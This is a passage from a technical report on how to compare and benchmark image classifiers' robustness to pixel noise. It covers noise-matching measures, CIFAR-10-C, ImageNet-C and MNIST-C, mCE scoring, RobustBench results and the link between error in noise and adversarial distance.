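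*What's the relationship between CNNs and communication systems?* (2020), however, finds that concentrated noise does more damage than thinly spread noise when the two are compared at equal signal-to-noise ratio on photographs of flowers. When the experimenters enlarged salt-and-pepper dots into squares, triangles or rhombuses, the error rate rose. A block of identical wrong pixels survives the averaging in a network's filters, and it can look like a real shape. Squared error doesn't depend on how the wrong pixels are arranged, so scattered dots and a solid block can have the same squared error.

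### Other ways to match

**Signal-to-noise ratio** divides the strength of the picture by the squared error, because the same noise should matter less in a stronger picture. Within one dataset, a ratio of dataset averages ranks noise levels exactly as squared error does. Between datasets, the comparison depends on how signal is defined. With noise of σ = 0.1, defining signal as the mean of *x*² gives ratios of 11 on MNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10, so MNIST looks noisier. Defining it as the variance of the pixels gives 9.5 and 6.3, so CIFAR-10 looks noisier. The ratio is still useful as a description, and *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) lists the average for its noise corruptions on each of three datasets. Anyone who reports the ratio should also define signal.

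**Perceptual similarity** measures try to follow human judgement. The best known is structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares two images *x* and *y* in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\;\cdot\;\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}.$$

Here μ is the mean in the window, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Noise lowers the score because it adds variance unrelated to the original pattern.

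Akbiyik (2023), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, used SSIM to build a conversion table from 200 photographs of dogs. A score of 0.5 corresponds to σ = 0.092, *p* = 0.046 and, in this report's units, *c* = 45. At that score, the salt-and-pepper noise has about 1.8 times the squared error of the Gaussian noise, and at 0.9 it has about three times as much. Akbiyik prefers SSIM partly because earlier studies found it closer to human opinion and partly because PSNR produced more outliers across images for most noises. The second argument is weak, because the number of outliers is little evidence of whether two noises are equally hard to see through. Akbiyik acknowledges that SSIM also failed on occlusion, where a black square hides part of the picture.

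In the CIFAR-10 results above, matching by SSIM moves the noise levels in the right direction but not nearly far enough. At an SSIM of 0.67, accuracy is 40% with Gaussian noise and would be about 83% with salt-and-pepper noise, judging by the two nearest rows. SSIM is even less suitable for MNIST. With the usual constants, a patch of black background scores about 0.01 after clipped Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, and exactly 1 after Poisson noise of any strength.

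Newer measures compare the two images' representations inside a trained neural network. One of them, LPIPS, can even rank two types of noise in the opposite order from squared error. At the mildest severity, Becker and colleagues found 1.7 times as much squared error under salt-and-pepper noise as under Gaussian noise, but a slightly smaller LPIPS distance (0.309 against 0.329). They use all such measures to describe the distortion, not to predict how hard the task becomes. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) expresses each corruption as the σ of the Gaussian noise that gets the same score. This σ is easy to picture, but it holds only for the measure used to calculate it.

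**Human accuracy** is arguably the fairest basis for comparing noise levels when the aim is a classifier that sees as well as people do. It also shows where a test should stop, because a label is not a reasonable target once people can no longer recognise the image. *SwordBench* leaves out the strongest severity for this reason. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested networks over the full range from the original image to complete distortion and compared them with human results. They found a larger gap between networks and people than fixed-level benchmarks had shown. This approach requires an experiment with human subjects for every dataset and type of noise, although Shen and colleagues found that some corruptions affect people similarly and could share data. Noise levels that are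 equally hard for people may also differ greatly in difficulty for a network.

**Equal accuracy loss in a reference model** measures difficulty directly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper, divides each network's error by that of AlexNet, an older network, to make the corruptions comparable without changing the noise levels. An experimenter can also use a reference model to choose the levels, so that each noise lowers its accuracy by the same amount. With the CLIP classifier as reference, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 matches salt-and-pepper noise with *p* slightly above 0.22, not 0.032. This suits a comparison of regularisers, because there is the same amount of lost accuracy to recover under each noise. But the matched levels depend on the peculiarities of the reference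 model, as the contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet shows. They also can't show which noise the reference model handles best, since they were chosen to make its accuracy loss equal.

### Levels matched by eye

Many studies judge noise levels by eye instead of using these methods. At the German Aerospace Center, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues took their salt-and-pepper levels from earlier work on detecting road defects, then chose Gaussian levels through preliminary experiments, aiming for "comparable perceived degradation". The formulas above show how the two sets compare on CIFAR-10, though the clipped values are estimates.

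| Level | Gaussian σ | Squared error, unclipped | Squared error, clipped | Salt-and-pepper *p* | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.063 |

At the mild level, the salt-and-pepper noise has about 1.6 times the squared error of the Gaussian noise. At the strong level, the Gaussian noise has four times the squared error of the salt-and-pepper noise, or twice as much if the images were clipped. From mild to strong, the unclipped Gaussian error grows 25-fold and the salt-and-pepper error only fourfold, so accuracy plotted against "mild, moderate, strong" would fall faster under Gaussian noise for that reason alone.

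The study ranks the noises only at the strong level, where networks trained with some noise did best on salt-and-pepper noise. At that level, the squared error of the Gaussian noise also exceeds that of the salt-and-pepper noise by the most, so the ranking may reflect the chosen levels and not the networks. The ranking is even harder to interpret if the experimenters added the noise after normalisation, because σ = 0.5 would then be about 0.125 on the pixel scale, and the Gaussian noise would have only a quarter of the salt-and-pepper noise's squared error.

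The ranking could still be right. At *p* = 0.2, four fifths of the pixels are intact, and a network can learn to discount the conspicuous black and white ones. A fair test at equal squared error would pair *p* = 0.2 with unclipped Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, or *p* = 0.4 with clipped Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues say the general pattern stayed the same in preliminary runs at *p* = 0.4, but they give no accuracies to compare with the Gaussian ones. Their comparisons within a single noise type, such as the effect of adding more noisy training images, don't depend on how the noise levels are matched.

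### Reporting whole curves

No conversion makes the noises equally hard for every classifier, so it is safest to report accuracy over the full range of strengths. In the CIFAR-10 table above, salt-and-pepper noise needs about 14 times the squared error of Gaussian noise to bring accuracy to about 80%. The factor falls to 11 at about 65% accuracy and to 7 near 40%, a change that results from a single level would hide.

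A useful curve starts where the noise has almost no effect and continues until accuracy is close to chance. *ConwayNet* uses nine levels of each noise, with σ from 0.08 to 1.2, *c* from 60 down to 0.4, and *p* from 0.03 to 0.9. If each level multiplies the squared error by roughly the same factor, the points are spaced about evenly on a logarithmic axis. The axis should show the squared error measured after clipping and rounding, with the original σ, *c* or *p* marked beside it so that others can reproduce the test.

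The easiest way to compare two training methods is to fix an accuracy, say 70%, and find how much noise each method tolerates before falling below it. If their curves of accuracy against noise level cross, the better method depends on the noise level, and the report should give the crossing point instead of a single winner. A study that can report only one number per noise type should state the rule it used to match noise levels across types, and check that the methods rank the same under a second rule, such as equal accuracy loss in the unregularised network.

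## Standard noisy test sets and how they are scored

A published test set fixes the kinds of noise, their strengths and the random draws, so laboratories that use the same set test their classifiers on identical images. Most other sets follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities each to the ImageNet validation photographs, giving 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and MNIST-C adapts the idea to handwritten digits.

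### What CIFAR-10-C contains

The 15 corruptions fall into four groups. The noise group has Gaussian, shot (Poisson) and impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise. The blurs imitate an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a fast zoom. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness changes, and the digital group has contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

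Researchers can tune a method on four extra corruptions, one per group, without using the main 15. The extra corruption in the noise group is speckle noise, which adds *xε* to a pixel of brightness *x*, where ε is a normally distributed random number. The standard deviation of speckle noise grows in proportion to brightness, while that of shot noise grows with the square root of brightness.

Each corruption has its own array file of 50,000 images. On the download page by Hendrycks and Dietterich, the first 10,000 are the test images at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the test images at severity 5. One label file serves all the others. Picking out one noise at one severity takes a few lines:

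```
s = 3                                 # severity, from 1 to 5
x = load("gaussian_noise.npy")[10000*(s-1) : 10000*s]
y = load("labels.npy")[:10000]        # the same for every severity
```

The Python library detectors lists the 15 main and 4 extra corruptions together in its loading code. A script that averages over every file therefore covers 19 corruptions, while the standard score covers only the main 15. The difference is small but matters when comparing the best classifiers. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, has an accuracy of 93.80% on all 19 corruptions and 93.54% on the 15.

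### The five severities

YAMLE's adapted copy of the benchmark code contains three sets of noise strengths and selects one by image size. Images of 65 pixels or more get the ImageNet-C strengths, which are also the first five of the nine levels that Cohen and Gilmore use. Images of 64 pixels get weaker noise, and images of 32 pixels or fewer get much weaker noise still. The strengths for the smallest images are probably those used in the CIFAR-10-C files, though the code doesn't name that dataset. The table gives each setting, followed in brackets by its expected squared error on CIFAR-10 before clipping.

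| Noise | Strengths | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ | small images | 0.04 (0.0016) | 0.06 (0.0036) | 0.08 (0.0064) | 0.09 (0.0081) | 0.10 (0.010) |
| Poisson, *c* | small images | 500 (0.0009) | 250 (0.0019) | 100 (0.0047) | 75 (0.0063) | 50 (0.0095) |
| Salt-and-pepper, *p* | small images | 0.01 (0.0031) | 0.02 (0.0063) | 0.03 (0.0094) | 0.05 (0.016) | 0.07 (0.022) |
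| Gaussian, σ | ImageNet-C | 0.08 (0.0064) | 0.12 (0.014) | 0.18 (0.032) | 0.26 (0.068) | 0.38 (0.14) |
| Poisson, *c* | ImageNet-C | 60 (0.0079) | 25 (0.019) | 12 (0.039) | 5 (0.095) | 3 (0.16) |
| Salt-and-pepper, *p* | ImageNet-C | 0.03 (0.0094) | 0.06 (0.019) | 0.09 (0.028) | 0.17 (0.053) | 0.27 (0.085) |

Anyone with the CIFAR-10-C files can determine which noise strengths the dataset uses by subtracting the clean test images from the noisy ones. For salt-and-pepper noise, twice the average absolute change is *p*. For Gaussian noise, the average squared change should be slightly below the figures in brackets.

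The three noises differ in strength at equal severity, so a ranking by accuracy partly reflects the chosen levels. With the small-image strengths, salt-and-pepper noise has 1.5 to 2.2 times the squared error of Gaussian noise, while Poisson noise has between half the squared error of Gaussian noise and nearly the same amount. At severity 1, salt-and-pepper noise has more than three times the squared error of Poisson noise. The ImageNet-C strengths match better than they appear to in the table, because clipping removes much of the strongest Gaussian and Poisson noise. After clipping, the squared errors at severity 5 are, by a rough calculation, about 0.09 for Gaussian, 0.10 for Poisson and 0.085 for salt-and-pepper noise.

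ImageNet-C uses much stronger noise than CIFAR-10-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, σ = 0.10, falls between the first and second ImageNet-C levels. At severity 5, the ImageNet-C strengths give CIFAR-10 images 14 times the squared error that the CIFAR-10-C strengths do under Gaussian noise, 17 times under Poisson noise and 4 times under salt-and-pepper noise. Results from a study that applies the ImageNet-C strengths to CIFAR images therefore can't be compared with results on CIFAR-10-C, even if both use the label "severity 1 to 5".

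This can happen by accident. The functions in PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A user who enlarges CIFAR-10 images to that size, whether for this package or for YAMLE, gets the ImageNet-C strengths. The enlargement also weakens the noise, from σ = 0.38 to an effective value of about 0.05, so the result matches neither test set. Other studies choose their own levels. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues start at σ = 0.1, where the small-image levels end.

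### Stored files or fresh noise

The benchmark's instructions on Ecosyste.ms recommend using the stored files because they make results deterministic and consistent. Stored files also matter for ImageNet-C because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which adds slight compression damage that freshly generated noise lacks. CIFAR-10-C is stored as arrays, and its 2.9 GB download is the size that 19 corruptions of 50,000 images need at one byte per value, so the arrays are uncompressed. On CIFAR-10-C, fresh noise with the right formula and strength should therefore give nearly the same accuracy as the stored files.

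Scores on stored test images can still depend on preprocessing. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that *RobustBench*, their library and public ranking of robust classifiers, used to resize and crop ImageNet-C images that were already the right size. When they removed this step in May 2022, the top two entries in their ImageNet ranking changed places.

Fixed files also limit a study to five noise strengths, and the small-image levels stop at σ = 0.10, where many classifiers are still far above chance. A study that needs whole accuracy curves has to generate its own noise. It can include the five standard strengths among its levels and check that accuracy there agrees with accuracy on the stored files.

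### MNIST-C

For *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 corruptions and kept 15. They gave each a single strength, tuned so that convolutional networks made errors but people could still read the digits. They also wanted corruptions that a real system might meet, and avoided groups with nearly the same effect on accuracy. The final set includes shot and impulse noise but not plain Gaussian noise, so anyone who wants to test all three on MNIST must generate the Gaussian noise themselves.

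The *MNIST-C* (2019) download page offers the 16 rejected corruptions as a separate file. They include speckle noise and "pessimal" noise, which is Gaussian noise with correlations between neighbouring pixels. Mu and Gilmer trained those correlations to harm one network as much as possible, then kept them fixed. Pessimal noise lies between random noise and an adversarial attack, because it exploits a network's weaknesses without adapting to the individual image.

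The paper doesn't give the noise strengths, but the pixel changes that Cohen and Gilmore measured imply *p* = 0.17 for the impulse noise and *c* = 3 for the shot noise. These are the fourth and fifth ImageNet-C levels, respectively, and are far stronger than the levels used for small images. The two noises also differ in strength on MNIST, where the impulse noise has a squared error of 0.082 and the shot noise has 0.044 before clipping and about half that after.

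Most of the average error on MNIST-C comes from corruptions other than noise. A simple network that Mu and Gilmer trained on clean digits has an average error of 8.8% over the 15 corruptions. Moving the digit within the frame and replacing it with its outlines account for 58% of that error. The two types of noise account for only 5%, so a regulariser that eliminated every error due to noise would barely change the average.

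### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let $\bar E_c(f)$ be the error rate of classifier *f* on corruption *c*, averaged over the five severities. To get the classifier's corruption error (CE), Hendrycks and Dietterich divide this average by AlexNet's:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\mathrm{AlexNet})}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average CE over the 15 corruptions, with AlexNet as the reference network that makes them comparable. The relative version counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

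$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c(f)=\frac{\bar E_c(f)-E_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)}{\bar E_c(\mathrm{AlexNet})-E_{\mathrm{clean}}(\mathrm{AlexNet})}.$$

Take ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, under Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C. Its error is 23.9% on clean photographs and about 70.9% on average over the five severities. AlexNet's figures are 43.5% and 88.6%. The two scores are then

$$\mathrm{CE}=\frac{70.9}{88.6}\approx 80\%,\qquad \mathrm{Relative\ CE}=\frac{70.9-23.9}{88.6-43.5}=\frac{47.0}{45.1}\approx 104\%.$$

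ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet on the noisy photographs, but it loses slightly more accuracy when the noise is added. Across all corruptions, its mCE is 76.7% and its relative mCE is 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from such figures that years of better networks had improved general accuracy but done almost nothing for robustness itself.

Relative CE is useful only alongside the clean error, because a classifier that gives every image the same label loses no accuracy to noise and so has a relative CE of zero. Similarly, a regulariser that lowers clean accuracy can improve relative CE without labelling any more noisy images correctly.

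Relative CE also becomes unstable when the reference model loses little accuracy. Mu and Gilmer use the same formula on MNIST-C, with one severity and their simple network as the reference. Brightening the digits lowers that network's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. One of the adversarially trained networks loses 88 points, so its relative CE for brightness is about 4,600%. Brightness alone contributes 309 of the 579 points in that network's relative mCE.

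Papers on CIFAR-10-C usually skip the division and report the plain average error or accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow this because they say any reference will do, even one with 100% error, which turns the mCE into a plain average. The likely reasons for skipping it are that the AlexNet errors they print are for ImageNet-C, the CIFAR datasets have no agreed reference network, and a plain error rate is easier to interpret.

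Plain averaging also weights the corruptions differently from the normalised score. AlexNet's average error is 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, so in the normalised score one percentage point of error counts 1.6 times as much for brightness as for impulse noise. The plain average weights both equally, so resistance to noise counts slightly more.

The normalised score and the plain average error are both called mCE. Wiemann and colleagues, for example, describe their mCE as an error percentage. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the normalised mCE is 76.7%, while the plain average error, recalculated from the published figures, is about 61%. A reader who compares one paper's 61% with another's 77% could mistake the different calculation for a large gain in robustness.

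Noise makes up three of the 15 corruptions under either definition. A regulariser that cuts the error by 20 points on all three noises and changes nothing else lowers the plain average by 4 points, the same as one that cuts the error by 5 points on the other 12 corruptions and leaves the noise errors unchanged. A study of noise should therefore report the Gaussian, shot and impulse errors separately.

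### Training on the tested corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich tell researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. They allow training with other distortions, including uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring.

Mu and Gilmer tested the effect of breaking the rule against training on the test corruptions. Further training on a single corruption raised their simple network's accuracy on it to about 99% in almost every case. Training on all 31 candidate corruptions except the tested one raised average accuracy on the 15 test corruptions only from 91.2% to 92.6%. For impulse noise, accuracy was 95.2% after training on clean images, 95.8% after training on the other 30 corruptions and 98.7% after training on impulse noise itself.

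Excluding the exact corruption from training may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on altered CIFAR-10 images that never included motion blur. Geometric alterations such as shifts still improved accuracy on motion-blurred images, while colour changes did not. They suggest that overlaid shifted copies of a picture look much like a blur. Solarising, a photographic effect, can create bright pixels that resemble impulse noise.

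To measure the resemblance, they took a network trained on ordinary images and recorded the values in its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, for each picture *x*. An alteration *t* then has a signature, the average shift it causes in those values:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

The distance between a training method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average signature to the nearest signature among 100,000 sampled training alterations. Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 subsets of nine basic alterations and found that the rank correlation between this distance and the error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

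The training alteration nearest to the test corruption predicts the error better than the average alteration does, because networks learn from rare examples. When networks were trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, their error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. A training recipe that only occasionally produces something like noise can therefore do well on the noise files.

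Allowing training on uniform noise seems lenient, because uniform noise summed over the many pixels in a network's filters is close to normal. Training on it is therefore nearly the same as training on Gaussian noise. In a study of noise training, a strict ban on training with the test noises would be pointless. Testing on all three noises and marking the one used in training is more informative.

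### Overlapping corruptions and CIFAR-10-C-bar

Resemblance between corruptions also affects the average score. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained one network on images with corruption 1, another on images with corruption 2 and a third on clean images only. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of network *m* on corruption *c* divided by its clean accuracy, with *m* = 0 for the clean-trained network. The overlap between the two corruptions is

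$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{1}-R_2^{0}}{R_2^{2}-R_2^{0}}+\frac{R_1^{2}-R_1^{0}}{R_1^{1}-R_1^{0}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the tested one. If training on Gaussian noise brings 80% of the gain on shot noise that training on shot noise would bring, and the reverse figure is 70%, the overlap is 0.75. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 for unrelated ones.

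On 100 ImageNet classes, the three noises overlapped strongly with one another and more loosely with the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, and the pattern was similar for two network designs. Averaging over ImageNet-C therefore counts closely related abilities several times. Laugros and colleagues put the noises, blurs and pixelation in one group and the other seven corruptions in another, then examined published methods for improving robustness. One method, which trains on adversarially chosen noise, lowered the mean CE from 81% to 60% in the first group, but only from 73% to 68% in the second. It also made the network worse at handling two corruptions outside the benchmark, a uniform border and a uniform square covering part of the picture.

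They call such a benchmark unbalanced because they consider resisting blur no more valuable than resisting changes in brightness. That depends on the use, and the imbalance would be appropriate for a camera that mostly suffers from noise and blur. For a noise study, the overlap mainly means that gains on three noises should not be counted as three independent successes.

Mintun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-C-bar to test whether robustness gains on CIFAR-10-C carry over to different corruptions. They sampled new corruptions and kept those whose signatures were far from those of every corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Training methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on the new set, although some still beat ordinary training.

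Siedel and colleagues measured the effect for noise. They started with a network trained with random erasing, which blanks out part of each picture, and added patches of noise to the training images, using noise types that aren't in the test sets. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 78.4% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10-C-bar. Random erasing by itself helped more on CIFAR-10-C-bar, where it added 7.9 points, than on CIFAR-10-C, where it added 1.3. These figures are the best of three runs, but the differences are too large for that choice to explain. CIFAR-10-C-bar tests whether a method that helps with noise also helps with other damage. It can't replace a test with Gaussian, Poisson or salt-and-pepper noise, because its designers chose corruptions unlike them.

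### The RobustBench ranking

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their average accuracy over the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. In August 2025, its list had 23 entries, none from after 2022. The table shows a selection.

| Rank | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several networks combined, each with 95% of its weights removed | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| 2 | NoisyMix: blended and altered images, with added noise | 96.73% | 92.78% |
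| 3 | Adversarially chosen alterations from image-processing networks | 94.93% | 92.17% |
| 7 | AugMix: blends of several altered copies of each image | 95.83% | 89.09% |
| 12 | Adversarial training with extra data | 95.74% | 88.23% |
| 15 | Gaussian noise on half of each training batch | 93.24% | 85.04% |
| 23 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 73.46% |

RobustBench attaches a note to the 15th-place entry because Gaussian noise is one of the tested corruptions. The list no longer reflects the state of the art. Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% in December 2025 by training on computer-generated images repainted in the styles of various paintings. When they retrained NoisyMix for the same 600 passes through the data, it reached 92.8%, about 0.7 points lower.

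The ranking is a poor way to compare regularisers, because the entries also differ in network size, extra data and training time. It also gives each entry a single average, from which readers cannot tell how well it handles noise. But the library of Croce and colleagues provides many of the trained networks and can load CIFAR-10-C one corruption and one severity at a time, so anyone can measure those networks' accuracy on noise without training them.

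## How classifiers trained on clean images degrade

Networks trained only on clean images set the baseline that a regulariser has to beat. The way they fail is easiest to see in a linear classifier with the score *s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, whose sign decides the class. Let the margin *m* be the size of the score on the clean picture. Gaussian noise adds a normal random number with standard deviation σ‖*w*‖ to the score, so it flips the decision with probability

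$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below *t*. (The formula ignores clipping.)

The ratio *m*/‖*w*‖ is the distance *r* from the picture to the decision boundary, the surface on which the score is zero. The probability of error depends only on *r*/σ and rises abruptly as σ approaches *r*. For a picture 0.23 from the boundary, noise flips about two decisions in a million at σ = 0.05, 1% at σ = 0.1, 12% at σ = 0.2 and 28% at σ = 0.4. A test set contains pictures at many distances, so accuracy over the whole set falls more gradually than accuracy on any one picture.

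### Error in noise and distance to the boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn the formula around. If a fraction μ of a picture's noisy copies get the wrong label and the boundary is flat, the distance to the boundary is

$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate μ of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. The classifier labels the image correctly under 99% of these random changes, yet a change 24 times shorter causes an error if it is aimed straight at the boundary.

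Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used an adversarial attack to search for the nearest error. Most pictures lay close to the line the formula predicts. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary, and the attack found a poodle error at 0.189. An attack may miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits.

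If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ below one half of a picture's noisy copies, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This theorem holds for boundaries of any shape, and a flat boundary reaches the limit exactly. A training method that moves errors further from the noisy copies than the original limit allowed must therefore also have lowered the error rate in noise. The theorem applies to distances from the noisy copies, and the same formula holds for distances from the clean picture only if the boundary is roughly flat.

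Franceschi and colleagues prove how much curvature the argument can bear. They call a boundary locally approximately flat if, near the picture, it stays between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)*r* and (1 + γ)*r*. Let *L* be the length of noise that changes the label with probability ε. For Gaussian noise on *d* pixel values,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\zeta_1\sqrt d\;\le\;\frac{L}{r}\;\le\;(1+\gamma)\,\zeta_2\sqrt d ,$$

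where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on ε. At ε = 1% they are about 0.31 and 1.13, and the exact value for a flat boundary, 1/2.33 or 0.43, lies between them. A boundary with γ = 0.2 widens the range by only a fifth at each end.

They also treat sparse noise, in which a few pixels take most of the change, as a model of salt-and-pepper noise. To change the label, a random sparse disturbance must be roughly √(2*d* ln *d*) times as large as the most efficient one, measured by total absolute change. This factor is about 100 for MNIST and 220 for CIFAR-10. The estimates matched measurements on VGG-19 and on a linear classifier separating digits 0–4 from 5–9. The same theory correctly predicted that most photographs keep their label when stored with 3 bits, so the 8-bit rounding in a noise test should be harmless.

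Real salt-and-pepper noise has an effect that this model leaves out. It pulls every pixel's average towards mid-grey, so a linear classifier's average score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\tilde x)]=(1-p)\,s(x)+p\,s(\text{grey}),$$

a blend of the original picture's score and the score of a uniformly grey one. If the classifier happens to score plain grey strongly as the wrong class, the noise reduces the margin before any random variation comes in. Clipped Gaussian noise has a similar effect on MNIST, where it brightens the background.

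### MNIST

Mu and Gilmer used MNIST-C to test three classifiers that had no adversarial training: a simple convolutional network, a capsule network and ABS. The capsule network groups its units to represent parts of an object and their positions. ABS learns a model of how each digit looks and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. Cohen and Gilmore tested their own small convolutional network on the same files.

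| Classifier | Source | Clean | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | Mu and Gilmer | 99.22% | 98.26% | 95.20% |
| Capsule network | Mu and Gilmer | 99.39% | 98.27% | 85.45% |
| ABS | Mu and Gilmer | 98.99% | 97.34% | 97.10% |
| Small convolutional network | Cohen and Gilmore | 98.9% | 85.0% | 41.7% |

Impulse noise does more harm than shot noise in every row, which fits what each does to a black background. Shot noise leaves the background unchanged. At the apparent MNIST-C strength of *c* = 3, it also leaves 58% of the white stroke pixels white and turns only 5% of them fully black. Impulse noise at *p* = 0.17 turns about 54 of the 630 black background pixels into scattered white dots, which are the kind of small bright pattern a convolutional network detects.

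The impulse noise in MNIST-C is also several times stronger in squared error, so the table can't separate the effect of the background from that of strength. Another experiment by Cohen and Gilmore comes closer to separating them. They replaced pixels of MNIST digits with uniform random values, which have the same squared error on a black pixel as on a white one. Their ordinary convolutional network scored 74.4% when they replaced the digit's own pixels, and 67.0% when they replaced an equal number of background pixels instead. Noise confined to background at least three pixels from the digit still cut accuracy to 86.2%. The network therefore depends heavily on the background being black, even where the background carries almost no information about the digit.

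The gap between the two convolutional networks in the table is harder to explain. On the same test images, they differ by 0.3 percentage points on clean digits and by more than 53 points under impulse noise. Random variation in training doesn't explain the gap, because the standard deviation across five training runs of the weaker network was at most 2.7 points. The weaker network has two convolutional layers with no normalisation between them, but neither paper reports a test of which design or training choice matters. Accuracy on clean MNIST digits is evidently a very poor guide to accuracy on noisy ones.

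Cavey and colleagues blamed the uniform background of MNIST images for their 18% accuracy on that dataset, against 63% on CIFAR-10, but the background can't by itself cause a drop to 18%. An ordinary MNIST network tested by Ford and colleagues kept 96.9% accuracy at σ = 0.3, which is stronger noise than Cavey and colleagues used on either reading of their ambiguous noise level.

The fault more likely lies in the particular network. Cavey and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of 0.05, a hundred times the rate they used for CIFAR-10 and fifty times the rate Cohen and Gilmore used with the same optimiser on MNIST. A high rate can leave a network with large, erratic weights, though nobody has checked whether that happened here. The result shows the risk of drawing conclusions about datasets from one network each.

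### CIFAR-10-C

In *ODF-Net*, Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026) give recent baselines for all three noises. They trained two residual networks, with 18 and 50 layers. Shortcuts in these networks carry each block's input past the block. The table also includes two wide residual networks, which have more channels per layer. Each accuracy on noisy images is an average over the five severities, and ± marks the standard deviation over three training runs.

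| Network | Source | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Patel and colleagues | 86.3% | 62.4 ± 3.8% | 68.1 ± 3.2% | 61.9 ± 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Patel and colleagues | 86.3% | 59.2 ± 2.5% | 65.8 ± 1.7% | 62.7 ± 0.6% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Ford and colleagues | about 95% | not given | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Wide ResNet-40-2, trained with AugMix | Cohen and Gilmore | 91.0% | 68.8% | 74.5% | 76.3% |

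The first three networks lose between 18 and 42 points to noise that leaves the pictures easy to recognise. They are "clean-trained" only in the sense that their training included no noisy pictures, and they were still trained with regularisers. Patel and colleagues used weight decay and label smoothing, which softens the training labels, and Ford and colleagues used weight decay with random shifts and mirroring.

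Shot noise is easier than Gaussian noise for every network tested on both, as expected from its lower squared error at each severity. The relative difficulty of impulse noise varies between networks. Its squared error is nearly twice that of Gaussian noise on average, yet the ResNet-18 does about equally well on both, and the AugMix network does best on impulse noise. AugMix adds no pixel noise, but its usual alterations include solarising, which can resemble impulse noise. The last row therefore isn't a clean baseline for impulse noise.

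Accuracy under noise varies enough between training runs to affect comparisons of regularisers. Across runs, the ResNet-18's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on clean images and 3.8 points under Gaussian noise. The network is trained only to label clean images correctly. Many settings of the weights do this equally well, but they can place the decision boundary at different distances in directions along which clean images do not vary. Two training runs of the same network can easily differ by five points under Gaussian noise, which is as large as many published gains.

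### Accuracy by severity

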